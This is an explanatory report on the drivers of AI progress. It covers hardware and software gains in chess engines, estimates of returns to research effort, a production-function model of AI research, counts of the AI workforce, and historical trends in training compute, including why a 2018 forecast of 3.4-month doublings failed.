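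If productivity and research effort both rise steadily, more years of data do little to separate the effect of research effort from that of accumulated knowledge. Erdil and colleagues show this for the US economy, where the two series have a correlation of 0.974. Because of this, 67 yearly figures provide only about as much information for separating the two effects as three independent ones would.

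One remedy is to compare yearly changes instead of levels, so that a steady contribution from programmers no longer distorts the estimate. If computing drives progress, ratings should rise more in years when computing grows unusually fast. Thompson and colleagues ran this test on their data in an appendix. The estimate for chess fell from 242 points per tenfold increase in computing to 93, and changes in computing accounted for only 3% of the variation in yearly progress. For weather, the relation remained statistically significant only for forecasts three days ahead.

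These results weaken the causal interpretation, but they don't refute it. Yearly changes are small compared with the errors in measuring them, and such errors push the estimated effect towards zero. A new machine may also take more than a year to show its full benefit. The true effect on chess could well lie between the two estimates.

Nordhaus's price series gives another reason to doubt the higher figure. Between 1985 and 1995, the cost of computing halved about every 11 months. At 73 points per doubling, hardware alone would have added nearly 80 points a year if chess programs used all of that gain. But according to Grace, hardware and software together improved the best programs by about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007.

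Gains from hardware and from better programs are hard to separate in historical records. For example, the Swedish Chess Computer Association, as described by AI Impacts, rates programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware. Its top rating jumped in late 2008, when it moved to a computer with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores. The same update added Deep Rybka 3, a much stronger program. Two other rating lists recorded a large jump around that time without changing their hardware, so the new program must account for part of the increase. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, which Grace took as a measure of the hardware's effect.

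### Old programs on new machines

Chess allows a more direct test because old programs still work. An experimenter can run an old program on a modern computer, or slow a modern program to the speed of an old one, and change nothing else.

In *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke compared two versions of the chess program Stockfish, released about eight years apart. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13 to play equally well. Over the same period, good home processors became eight times faster. Software thus contributed five doublings and hardware three, for a total of 256-fold growth in effective computing, or a doubling every year. By this count, hardware accounts for 38% of the progress.

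The split between hardware and software gains is less clear in Elo points. Running Stockfish 3 on eight times the computing power gained it 189 points. On equal hardware, the gap between the versions was 379 points on a list that compares many programs, but 631 in the developers' own matches between Stockfish versions. These gaps include only the software gain, so total progress is the gap plus the 189 points from faster machines, and the hardware share is 23–33%. Hippke's estimate of 30–50% is too high because it divides 189 by the software gain alone.

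For a longer comparison, Hippke matched Stockfish 13 against Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s. On the same modern hardware, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none, which implies a rating gap of 941 ± 63 points due to software. Rebel was rated 2415 on a Pentium of its time, and Stockfish 13 is rated 3630 on a modern computer, a difference of 1,215 points. Subtracting the software gap leaves 274 points, or 23%, for about 200 times more computing. The statistical error alone allows a hardware share of 17–28%. The two ratings also come from different lists, which may not share the same zero point, and any offset between them would shift the hardware estimate by the same amount.

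The table converts these results to a common unit. The figure for BELLE combines Thompson's 200 points per level with Levy and Newborn's sixfold speed.

| Evidence on chess | What differs | Elo points per tenfold computing |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, levels | Computing and everything that rose with it | 242 |
| Thompson and colleagues, yearly changes | Computing growth relative to its average | 93 |
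| BELLE, ratings of 1400–2000 | Search depth only | about 260 |
| Stockfish 3, 8 times the computing | Computing only | about 210 |
| Rebel 6, 200 times the computing | Computing only | about 120 |

More computing clearly causes improvement, since nothing else changed in the last three rows. The size of the effect varies with the program and the range of speeds. Hippke expects the gains to approach zero as computing keeps increasing. If so, exponential growth in computing would eventually produce slower than linear improvement.

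The opposite experiment runs new software on old hardware. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, also by Hippke, puts Stockfish 8 at about 3400 points under tournament conditions and around 3000 with the computing power of a 1997 home computer. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, that year. Hippke estimates that Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on a home computer from 1994, which means home computers were fast enough several years before the software was written.

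### Software that needs fast hardware

Hardware and software may also depend on each other. Programmers tune their programs for the machines they have, and some methods are worthwhile only on fast ones. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke reports that slow hardware hurts neural-network chess programs more than traditional ones. Without the earlier growth in computing, such methods would have produced a smaller software gain, or none.

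This dependence matters for the claim that the two inputs reinforce each other. If better software makes each doubling of computing worth more Elo points, steady growth in both makes ratings rise faster and faster. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano proposed to test for it by measuring how much extra computing an old program needs to match a new one, on small machines and again on large ones. If the new program's advantage is greater on large machines, part of the progress comes from adapting to them.

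Hippke's Stockfish matches come close to this design. To make the two versions evenly matched, the old one had to be sped up by a factor of 32 or the new one slowed down by a factor of about 30. The new version's advantage was therefore almost the same at both speeds, though the second figure is based on only ten games. Both versions also came after nearly all of the changes that matter most over longer periods, so Rebel 6 would make a better test.

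The long record of computer chess shows little sign of strong reinforcement. Grace cites a 1994 estimate that programs had gained roughly 40 Elo points a year since 1960, compared with 50 a year between 1985 and 2007. Faster growth in computing after the mid-1980s could account for this modest rise. From 2006 to 2013, nearly all of the progress came in one jump. Grace estimates that programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades and attributes roughly half of that to hardware, based on estimates she calls "very noisy". Across the six areas she studied, better algorithms contributed between 50% and 100% as much as hardware did.

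### The effort behind better software

Experiments with old programs measure software progress but not the work that produced it. Erdil and colleagues had data on both for Stockfish. Its developers test proposed changes on Fishtest, a network of computers that plays large numbers of games. The researchers used the number of tests completed per day to measure research effort. To measure output, they converted Elo gains into algorithmic efficiency, counting about 99 points as a doubling.

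Between 2013 and 2024, the number of Stockfish tests grew by 23% a year and the program's efficiency by 55%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives returns to research of 2.4, but a full statistical model fitted to 255 observations gives only 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. In that model λ is 0.39, so doubling the number of tests raises the pace of progress by about 31%, and β is 0.48, so gains get harder to find. In the long run, 23% annual growth in testing would support only about 19% annual growth in efficiency. On this reading, efficiency grew by 55% a year because easier gains were still available.

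If better versions of Stockfish increased research effort proportionally, returns of 2.4 would lead to hyperbolic growth, while returns of 0.825 would let progress slow down. Two standard errors either side of 0.825 give a range of about 0.5 to 1.1, so even the better method doesn't establish which of these would happen. The conversion from Elo adds to the uncertainty. If a doubling of computing were worth 75 points instead of 99, the same data would give returns of about 1.1.

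Stockfish is still one of the better cases, because testing effort did not simply rise in step with efficiency. The data reject the hypothesis that effort has no effect (p = 0.004). But people may have contributed more testing when the program looked promising, so progress may also have increased effort. Stockfish's efficiency also jumped in 2020, when it began evaluating positions with a small neural network. A count of Stockfish tests doesn't include the wider research on neural networks that made this possible.

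Erdil and colleagues had only a single average rate of progress for each of four other kinds of software. They measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. The table's figures for growth in the number of authors are calculated from their simple ratios of growth rates.

| Software | Period | Efficiency doubles every | Growth of authors per year | Returns to research (90% range) |
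|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | about 89% | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | about 58% | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | about 9% | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | about 8% | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above one, and its data are the weakest. The two-year doubling time was inferred rather than measured directly. It combines a remark in another study, that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, with the usual two-year doubling of Moore's law.

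A single average also can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down within the period. The idea production function has three unknowns (λ, β and a constant), so identifying them takes at least four measurements of the technology's level, even with noiseless data. With fewer, the answer depends partly on the researchers' prior assumptions. Erdil and colleagues chose deliberately vague ones, which gave a 90% probability that the returns were between 0.03 and 37.5. One observation narrowed that range a great deal, but the narrower range is valid only if the equation is right and the number of authors is a fair measure of effort.

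### The value of another point

A linear rise in Elo can represent a large practical gain because the scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a gain of 50 points a year increases those odds by a third every year, which is exponential growth. On Thompson and colleagues' higher estimate, each tenfold increase in computing raises the odds about fourfold.

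The usefulness of a gain can also depend on the starting level. A program that gains 50 rating points a year takes 14 years to get from an average player's level to a professional's. Its rating rises steadily, but for most of that time it is no use to a professional who wants a strong opponent, and at the end it is an even match. Grace makes a similar point about machine translation, where one more percentage point of accuracy probably matters far more at 90% than at 30%. It removes a tenth of the remaining errors at 90%, but only about a seventieth at 30%.

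The choice of scale can change the shape of the curve, so Grace suggests judging whether self-improvement would accelerate by measuring results in the same units as the inputs. For chess software, that means measuring how much computing it saves. Stockfish's 32-fold gain in eight years comes to about 54% a year, but a comparison of two versions can't show whether that rate rose over time.

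## AI research from the 1950s to 2022: results against machines and people

Chess records relate computing power to results in a single game and contain little about the people who wrote the programs. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model AI research as a whole with one equation that includes both computing power and researchers, and compare its predictions with six measures of results. They find that results improved exponentially at a roughly constant rate, far more slowly than computing power grew. The test covers 1970 to 2022 because their figures for researchers start in 1970, although AI research began in the 1950s.

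### Computers, people and results

The stock of computing, K, is the combined speed of the computers that American businesses own. For each year, Douglas and Verstyuk divide private investment in computers by the price of computing speed to get the speed bought that year. They add this to the stock and subtract depreciation on older machines. K grows almost entirely because computing gets cheaper. Investment rises much more slowly, and machines lose their value quickly.

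The workforce, L, is the number of Americans working as computer systems analysts or computer scientists. It grew faster than total employment, but its growth slowed substantially after 2000. These workers' pay stayed at a constant multiple of the average wage from 1970 on, which Douglas and Verstyuk take as a sign that a simple headcount is good enough.

K and L both include far more than AI research. This isn't a problem if AI's share of each stays constant, because the AI part then grows at the same rate as the total.

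The results Douglas and Verstyuk track include the number of AI papers and patents published each year, the rating of the best chess program, and the best scores on two benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). The benchmarks are predicting words in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, and labelling pictures from the ImageNet collection.

Researchers stop using a benchmark once models solve it, so the sixth measure is an index that keeps adding new ones. It covers 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset, such as translation on a particular set of English and German sentences. Whenever a model beats the record on one of them, Douglas and Verstyuk calculate the percentage improvement. They average each day's improvements, giving more weight to combinations with more results. They then multiply the average by the number of improvements, divide by the number of combinations added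 over the past year, and raise the index by the resulting percentage.

### The equation and its one borrowed number

The model is a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard form in economics:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is the result and A is a constant that sets its level. The exponent α (alpha) is the elasticity of results with respect to computing, and 1−α is the elasticity with respect to people. Douglas and Verstyuk set α at 0.20. Doubling computing then raises results by 15%, doubling the workforce raises results by 74%, and doubling both doubles results.

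The estimate of α comes from payroll data. In this model, one more worker adds (1−α)·Y/L to output. If employers compete for staff, they pay each worker about what that worker adds, so total pay is about a fraction 1−α of output. In 2017, pay made up about 80% of the value added by the American research and development industry, which leaves 20% for capital and gives an α of about 0.2. The same calculation for the whole American economy gives about 0.45.

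Fitting α to the results would have the same problem as the chess estimates, because computing and staff rise together. Managers also buy more machines and hire more people when research is going well, so progress partly causes the inputs to grow. With α fixed in advance, only A remains to fit, and A moves the predicted curve up or down without changing its slope.

The growth rate of Y is a weighted average of the growth rates of the inputs:

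g_Y = α·g_K + (1−α)·g_L

If computing doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years. With an exponent of 0.2 on computing, this alone doubles results in a decade, since 32^0.2 = 2. If the workforce also grows by 3% a year, results double about every 7.5 years, and with 6% growth, about every six.

### Half a century of steady growth

Papers and patents doubled about every ten years over the period. Growth in computing would produce that rate even if the workforce had not grown, so the predicted curve is slightly too steep for these two measures. Both are mostly above the curve in the early decades and mostly below it in the last decade.

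The table gives the fit for each measure. R² is the share of the variation in a measure that the model accounts for.

| Result | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 25 | 0.93 |
| Papers | 26 | 0.88 |
| Chess rating | 22 | 0.79 |
| Benchmark index | 14 | 0.73 |
| Language benchmark | 9 | 0.71 |
| Image benchmark | 12 | 0.66 |

These R² values overstate how well the model fits, because any two steadily rising curves match fairly well. If results grow at a constant rate and a model predicts half that rate, R² is still 0.75, which is about the value for chess and the benchmark index. Douglas and Verstyuk point out that their model fits much better than a doubling of results every two years, but that alternative is easy to beat.

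The evidence for constant growth before 2000 is also thin. The series have one observation per decade until then and one per year afterwards, so only three of the 26 observations for papers predate 2000. Douglas and Verstyuk note that the "AI winters", periods of reduced funding and disappointed hopes in 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, don't stand out in their framework. With data only for 1970, 1980 and 1990, a slump of a few years could easily go unnoticed.

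### Benchmarks that improved faster

Chess performance and the benchmark index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than the model predicts. Patents grew just as fast after 2012. This could mean progress sped up, but Douglas and Verstyuk's measures of results and inputs may account for much of the difference.

If we treat a chess rating as the logarithm of performance, a linear rise in ratings counts as exponential growth. Grace found that ratings rose by 50 points a year, which doubles the odds of winning against a fixed opponent every 2.4 years.

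The benchmark index has a similar problem. If a model cuts its errors from 2% to 1%, the improvement counts as 50% when the benchmark reports errors but only 1% when it reports accuracy. The index also divides by the number of new benchmarks, so if researchers introduced half as many and the improvements stayed the same, it would grow about twice as fast. Only 1,106 of the 8,858 combinations have ten or more results, so most contain little information about long-run progress.

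The language and image scores have a maximum, so a program that labels more than half of the pictures correctly cannot double its accuracy.

AI's share of all computing was probably not constant either. Douglas and Verstyuk compare the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, with total American investment in computer equipment. Nvidia's revenue equaled 1% of that investment in 2001, 3% in 2010 and 18% in 2022. If AI's share of computing also grew sixfold between 2010 and 2022, results would double about every seven years instead of every ten, which is still well short of the benchmarks.

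They also consider the case where computing for the whole field doubled about every six months, as the computing used to train leading models did in those years. At α = 0.2, results would then double every 2.5 years, as fast as the benchmarks. But such fast growth is hard to believe for the whole field. Doubling every six months for twelve years multiplies computing about 17-million-fold, while computing in general grew only 64-fold. AI's share of all computing would have had to rise about 260,000-fold, which means it started at 0.0004% at most. Training runs can grow that much because they can go from a few chips to a large part of the field's machines, but the field as a whole already had many machines in 2010.

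### What payroll can't measure

A payroll share is an uncertain guide to what computing contributes to AI. The 20% that doesn't go to staff also pays for buildings, laboratory equipment and energy, so Douglas and Verstyuk say that 0.2 could be an upper bound. The figure also comes from a single year and from a research industry much broader than AI. Capital's share of the whole economy has risen over recent decades, and if it rose in research too, 0.2 is too high for the early part of the period.

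Other errors could make 0.2 too low. Payroll reflects what people add to their employer's income, which may differ from what they add to benchmark scores. The Cobb-Douglas form also assumes that the split between pay and capital stays the same however cheap computing becomes. If AI developers spend a growing share of their budgets on machines, α rises over time. With computing doubling every two years and a constant workforce, predicted results double every 20 years at α = 0.1 and every 4.4 years at α = 0.45.

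Douglas and Verstyuk see some support for their α value of 0.2 in scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's performance from its training compute. The exponents in these formulas mostly lie between 0.05 and 0.15, not far from 0.2. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because a scaling law describes what happens when someone trains the same kind of model with more compute, whereas α is supposed to describe a whole field in which people keep inventing new kinds. Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that the two numbers needn't match.

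### An equation without feedback

Nothing in the equation lets better AI speed up research. With A constant, results can grow super-exponentially only if an input accelerates.

That may have happened since the data end. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics about the field, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022. With a weight of 0.2 on computing, results would grow 27% a year at that rate, compared with 7% when computing doubles every two years. Once computing grows steadily at the faster rate, results grow exponentially again.

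The equation also ignores that discoveries last. It treats each year's results as the product of that year's machines and people. This is reasonable for papers, which researchers write anew every year, but not for chess ratings. If half the programmers quit, the model would predict much weaker chess programs, even though the existing ones would play as well as before. In their supplement, Douglas and Verstyuk concede that A would have to rise to prevent such a drop.

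In the idea production function, by contrast, new discoveries add to old ones, and performance can grow faster or slower than effort. Douglas and Verstyuk's equation makes performance grow exactly as fast as effort, which assumes returns to research of one. If the true growth of the benchmark index is twice what the model predicts, returns could be two, or effort could have grown twice as fast as their data on computing and staff suggest. They raise the possibility that A itself is growing exponentially and leave the effect of AI on research productivity to later work.

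### How many people do AI research?

People have a weight of 0.8 in the model, so an error in their growth rate matters four times as much as the same error for computing. Yet nobody has a reliable count of the world's AI researchers.

*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), an analysis of online career profiles by the think tank Interface, covers more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals worldwide in September 2025, excluding those who work in China. Most are software and data specialists or people with some knowledge of AI. Researchers and engineers who specialise in AI make up about one in seven in both San Francisco and Germany. If that share held across all 1.6 million, there would be about 230,000 of these specialists.

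Publication records give figures of the same order of magnitude. Peng's *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists* describes a study by a United Nations office and the firm Dongbi Data that covered nearly 200,000 researchers. Stanford HAI uses a wider definition that includes inventors and people who publish datasets or models. Its 2025 figures total about 523,000 people in 21 countries, again excluding China.

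Estimates for the United States alone vary widely with the definition used. zhangxinyue (2025), in an article on the Dongbi study, reports just over 63,000 AI researchers, while Stanford HAI counts 220,520 authors and inventors. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, estimate that 519,000 Americans build or deploy AI systems. Their institute's older definition, based on occupation, would put the total at nearly 28 million.

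The narrowest counts include only the companies that build the most advanced models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, puts their research staff at around 5,000. It also cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who thought fewer than 150 people could be trusted with the budget for one of these models.

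### Papers, authors and job titles

No worldwide count of AI researchers covers enough years to give a growth rate, so this section uses papers, patents and national figures instead. The growth rates and doubling times in the table are calculated from the first and last counts.

| What the count covers | Period | First count | Last count | Growth per year | Doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
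| AI publications, narrow definition | 2000–2024 | just under 10,000 | 60,000 | 8% | 9 years |
| AI publications in computer science | 2013–2024 | 102,000 | 258,000 | 9% | 8 years |
| AI journal papers, broad definition | 2015–2024 | 308,900 | 954,500 | 13% | 5.5 years |
| AI researchers in China | 2015–2024 | under 10,000 | 52,000 | over 20% | under 4 years |
| AI patents granted | 2010–2024 | 3,866 | 131,121 | 29% | 2.8 years |
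| Papers at five leading AI conferences | 2017–2025 | about 2,445 | 19,800 | 30% | 2.7 years |

The narrow publication count comes from Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined*, and the broad one comes from a white paper that China Daily describes. The computer science and patent figures come from Stanford HAI, and the number of Chinese researchers comes from zhangxinyue. The conference information comes from *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026).

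The largest count of AI publications for 2024 is 16 times the smallest. Some of the difference comes from whether a count includes papers that apply AI to medicine or physics, and some comes from language. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the software behind one widely used count reads only English titles and abstracts, and that the underlying databases lack many Chinese journals.

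Paper counts also omit much of the work behind the best AI systems. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced about 92% of notable AI models in 2025, but only 11.5% of 2024 AI papers with known author affiliations. If researchers move from universities to companies that publish little, the number of papers can stay flat while research effort grows.

The conference figures probably overstate the field's growth. One of the five conferences accepted only 198 papers in 2017, so its later growth partly reflects its rise within the field. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* reports that growth picked up from 2022 and that the total rose in a single recent year by more than the entire 2017 count. The size of that increase doesn't prove acceleration, because at a steady 30% a year the total would have risen by about 4,600 in the last year.

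China received 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024, up from less than 20% about a decade earlier. Americans received 12%, but their patents receive over half of all citations from later patents. The faster growth in patents after 2012 may therefore reflect a change in who files them as much as a change in the pace of invention. Patents and papers have both recently grown more slowly than their long-run averages, by 8.2% and 6.3% respectively in 2024.

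Counting authors avoids some of these problems but gives a student with one paper the same weight as a full-time researcher. The count also depends on who qualifies as an AI researcher. The Dongbi study finds 52,000 AI researchers in China, while the report behind Times Higher Education's article finds 30,000. If statisticians start to describe their usual work as machine learning, the number of AI authors rises without any additional research.

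Job titles are also an unreliable guide to who develops AI. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita trained a classifier to read the duties in American job advertisements. It classified 94% of advertisements for machine learning engineers as AI development work, but only 52% of those for data scientists. To estimate employment, they assume that AI's share of the advertisements in each occupation equals its share of existing jobs. In a growing field, AI work may make up a larger share of advertisements than of existing jobs, which would make the estimate too high.

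The Cobb-Douglas model's predictions vary substantially across these estimates of workforce growth. If computing doubles every two years and α = 0.2, results double about every five years when the workforce grows 9% a year, the rate for computer science papers. The doubling time falls to 3.2 years at 20%, the rate for researchers in China, and to 2.5 years at 30%, the rate for conference papers. Workforce growth at either of the higher rates could explain most or all of the fast progress on benchmarks, even if AI did not speed up research.

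## Training compute from 1950 to 2026: a trend that sped up and a forecast that failed

Computing is easier to measure than the AI workforce, because outsiders can often estimate how much a particular model used. Training compute is the clearest case of an input that grew super-exponentially for a time. It doubled about every 20 months until around 2010 and about every six months after that. In 2018 the AI developer OpenAI calculated that the computing used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, but that pace did not last. If it had, a run in 2026 would have used more than 10,000 times as much computing as the largest one known.

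### Measuring a training run

One way to estimate training compute is to count the arithmetic operations. Running a neural network on one example takes a known number of multiplications and additions. Training on that example takes about three times as many, because the program also works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust it. Multiplying the training count per example by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data gives the total.

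The other way is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the analysis behind the 3.4-month figure, applies both methods to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its developers trained it on 1.2 million pictures, 90 times each, and processing a picture once takes 0.75 billion multiply-add pairs. Counting two operations per pair and tripling that to account for training gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. They used two graphics chips, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations a second, for five to six days. Assuming one-third utilisation, that also comes to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

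Most estimates are less certain. OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of 2 or 3 for models since 2012 and within a factor of 10 for older ones. *Data on AI Models*, the documentation for Epoch AI's large public database, grades its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. Some developers reveal only that training took "months", which makes the compute hard to estimate.

Errors of this size matter little over long periods. If training compute grew 4.1x a year for 14 years, a tenfold error at one end could put the measured rate anywhere from 3.5x to 4.8x. Over two years, the same error could put it anywhere from 1.3x to 13x.

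### A step around 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems since 1952. Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many estimates. It looked at notable models (those that set records, had many users or citations, or were historically important) and frontier models (those among the ten largest when they came out).

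The first three rows of the table come from Sevilla and colleagues, and the next three from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis. The last row is Epoch AI's figure as of November 2026.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (19 models) | 1952–2010 | 1.5x | 21.3 months |
| Regular size (72 models) | 2010–2022 | 4.3x | 5.7 months |
| Unusually large (16 models) | 2015–2022 | 2.3x | 9.9 months |
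| Notable | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1x | 5.9 months |
| Frontier | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3x | 5.0 months |
| Frontier | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2x | 5.8 months |
| Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months |

Growth in training compute rose from 1.5x to more than 4x a year, so the curve is super-exponential over the whole period. But the acceleration came in one step, like the jumps in Nordhaus's series for the cost of computing. The exact date of the step is unclear because Sevilla and colleagues found no visible break, and their results barely change if the new era starts in 2012 instead of 2010. The evidence for the early trend is also thin, with only 19 models in 58 years, although OpenAI's separate estimates for 1959–2012 also show compute doubling about every two years.

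Epoch AI tested whether growth in training compute kept accelerating after 2010. It randomly resampled its notable models many times, and a hyperbolic curve fitted better than an exponential in only 24% of the samples, though Epoch AI could not rule out some acceleration. The hyperbolic curve never fitted better for frontier models, whose growth slowed around 2018.

The slow growth of the 16 unusually large models was probably misleading. Sevilla and colleagues picked the models by eye and warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise. OpenAI's language model GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about ten times what the slower trend implied. Growth of 4–5x a year from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, gives 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by GPT-4's release date, a range that includes the estimate.

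Few estimates exist for closed models released in 2026, because their developers publish too little about training. In September 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the compute used in the largest runs grew 4.3x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The newest model isn't always the largest, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how GPT-5 broke OpenAI's pattern of ever larger runs.

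Hardware for larger runs exists. In November 2026 the largest known AI data centre had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Running for 100 days at one-third utilisation, it could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest training run would also have reached about that size by then if compute had grown 5x a year since Grok 4. But there is no public estimate of a run that large.

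### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Epoch AI also broke down the growth in compute used for frontier training runs since 2018. The number of chips per run grew 1.69x a year, the length of runs 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 41% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. The three factors multiply to 3.6x a year, a little below the measured 4.2x, because the data for many models are incomplete.

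So chips got faster at the pace of Moore's law. If developers had kept training on the same number of chips for the same length of time, training compute would have grown about as slowly as it did before 2010.

More chips and longer runs cost money, and Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending. The cost of training the largest models has risen about 2.4x a year. A rough calculation supports this. The computing that a dollar buys has grown about 35% a year over the long run, though *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) cites estimates that this growth slowed in the decade before it was published. Before 2010, training compute grew only slightly faster than 35% a year, so budgets can't have grown much. Since then it has grown more than 4x a year, which would require budgets to grow roughly 3x a year. The difference from 2.4x may be partly due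 to chips that work faster by using less precise numbers.

Training compute could grow this fast because it started tiny. AlexNet needed only two graphics chips. According to OpenAI, the largest experiments used up to eight chips in 2012–2014 and up to a hundred in 2014–2016. New methods then let researchers spread one training run over many more chips. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth slowed around 2018 because experiments were no longer small compared with the available hardware. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, developers needed large dedicated clusters.

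### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase. The estimate was based on 15 systems, ending with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's DeepMind.

OpenAI wrote that costs would eventually limit the trend and that past growth couldn't show how long it would last. But the largest training runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. OpenAI therefore thought that growth could continue at this rate for several more years, and that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term".

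A doubling every 3.4 months is growth of 11.5x a year. The table extends the trend line that Lohn and Musser used, which reached about a million petaFLOPS-days, or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at the end of 2021. (A petaFLOPS-day is what a computer doing 10¹⁵ operations a second completes in a day.)

| Date | 3.4-month trend, FLOP | Largest known runs, FLOP | Trend divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 6 |
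| Start of 2022 | 9 × 10²⁵ | about 8 × 10²³ (trend for large models) | 110 |
| March 2023 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 90 |
| July 2025 | 5.5 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 1,100 |
| September 2026 | 1 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | about 19,000 |

The trend line reached Grok 4's level in September 2022, almost three years before Grok 4 came out. Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero itself would give figures about 50 times higher. Even if an undisclosed run in 2026 used 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the trend would still be more than 2,000 times too high.

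### Why the extrapolation failed

Some readers saw early on that the trend was too expensive to last. Ryan Carey examined its cost in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), two months after OpenAI's post. Epoch AI later cited his work for the point that training compute cannot outgrow Moore's law by a wide margin for many years. *On AI and Compute*, an essay on the debate, summarises a different argument from Ben Garfinkel, that if huge increases in computing had produced only the progress seen so far, people should expect less from further increases.

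In January 2022, Lohn and Musser calculated the cost of continuing this trend. At the prices Google charged for its AI chips, a petaFLOPS-day cost about $450, so the training run that the trend implied for the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million. The cost of a run would have passed that of finding the Higgs boson, about $13 billion, in May 2023, and the whole American GDP in June 2026. Even if the computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would have passed GDP only 11 months later.

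They found a similar limit on the number of chips. By the end of 2025, continuing the trend would have required every AI chip in every data centre to work on a single model for three years. Ten times as many chips would have delayed this limit by only a year.

GPT-3 was already well below the trend line, and Lohn and Musser concluded that the slowdown might have begun. They expected future progress to depend less on larger training runs and more on better algorithms and specialised applications. They were right that the 3.4-month doubling time could not last, but training compute kept growing 4–5x a year. They calculated that a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would take at least 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Little more than a year later, GPT-4 used about half that.

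OpenAI's choice of data also made growth look faster than it was. Sevilla and colleagues point out that the 15 systems mixed ordinary models with a few very large ones. A single line through both groups rises too steeply if the large ones come at the end. AlphaGo Zero was also unusual because most of its training compute went into simulating games of Go to produce training data. Epoch AI excludes AlphaGo Zero and a similar program from its preferred estimate for frontier models.

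An outlier at the end of one period also distorts the trend measured for the next. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven later models and concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much computing as AlphaGo Zero. Extrapolating from GPT-3 with a two-year doubling time would have given 8 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-4, which is too low by a factor of 25.

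Language models' training compute grew quickly while they caught up with the largest models, and that kind of growth can be mistaken for a lasting trend. It grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, twice as fast as that of notable models in general. Language models started small, and their growth slowed to about 5x a year once the largest of them reached the overall frontier around 2020.

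### What limits the present trend

Growth of 5x a year faces the same kinds of limits, only later. Anthropic's yearly spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's research overview, *AI scaling*. That is growth of about 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI. Three more years at 4x would bring Anthropic's spending to about $2.5 trillion a year. Some of this money pays for serving customers, but training comes out of the same budget.

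The companies that build the data centres are also approaching the limit of what they can fund from their operations. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their reserves. Epoch AI expects training compute to take much longer than 20 months to double if budgets can eventually grow only as fast as the economy.

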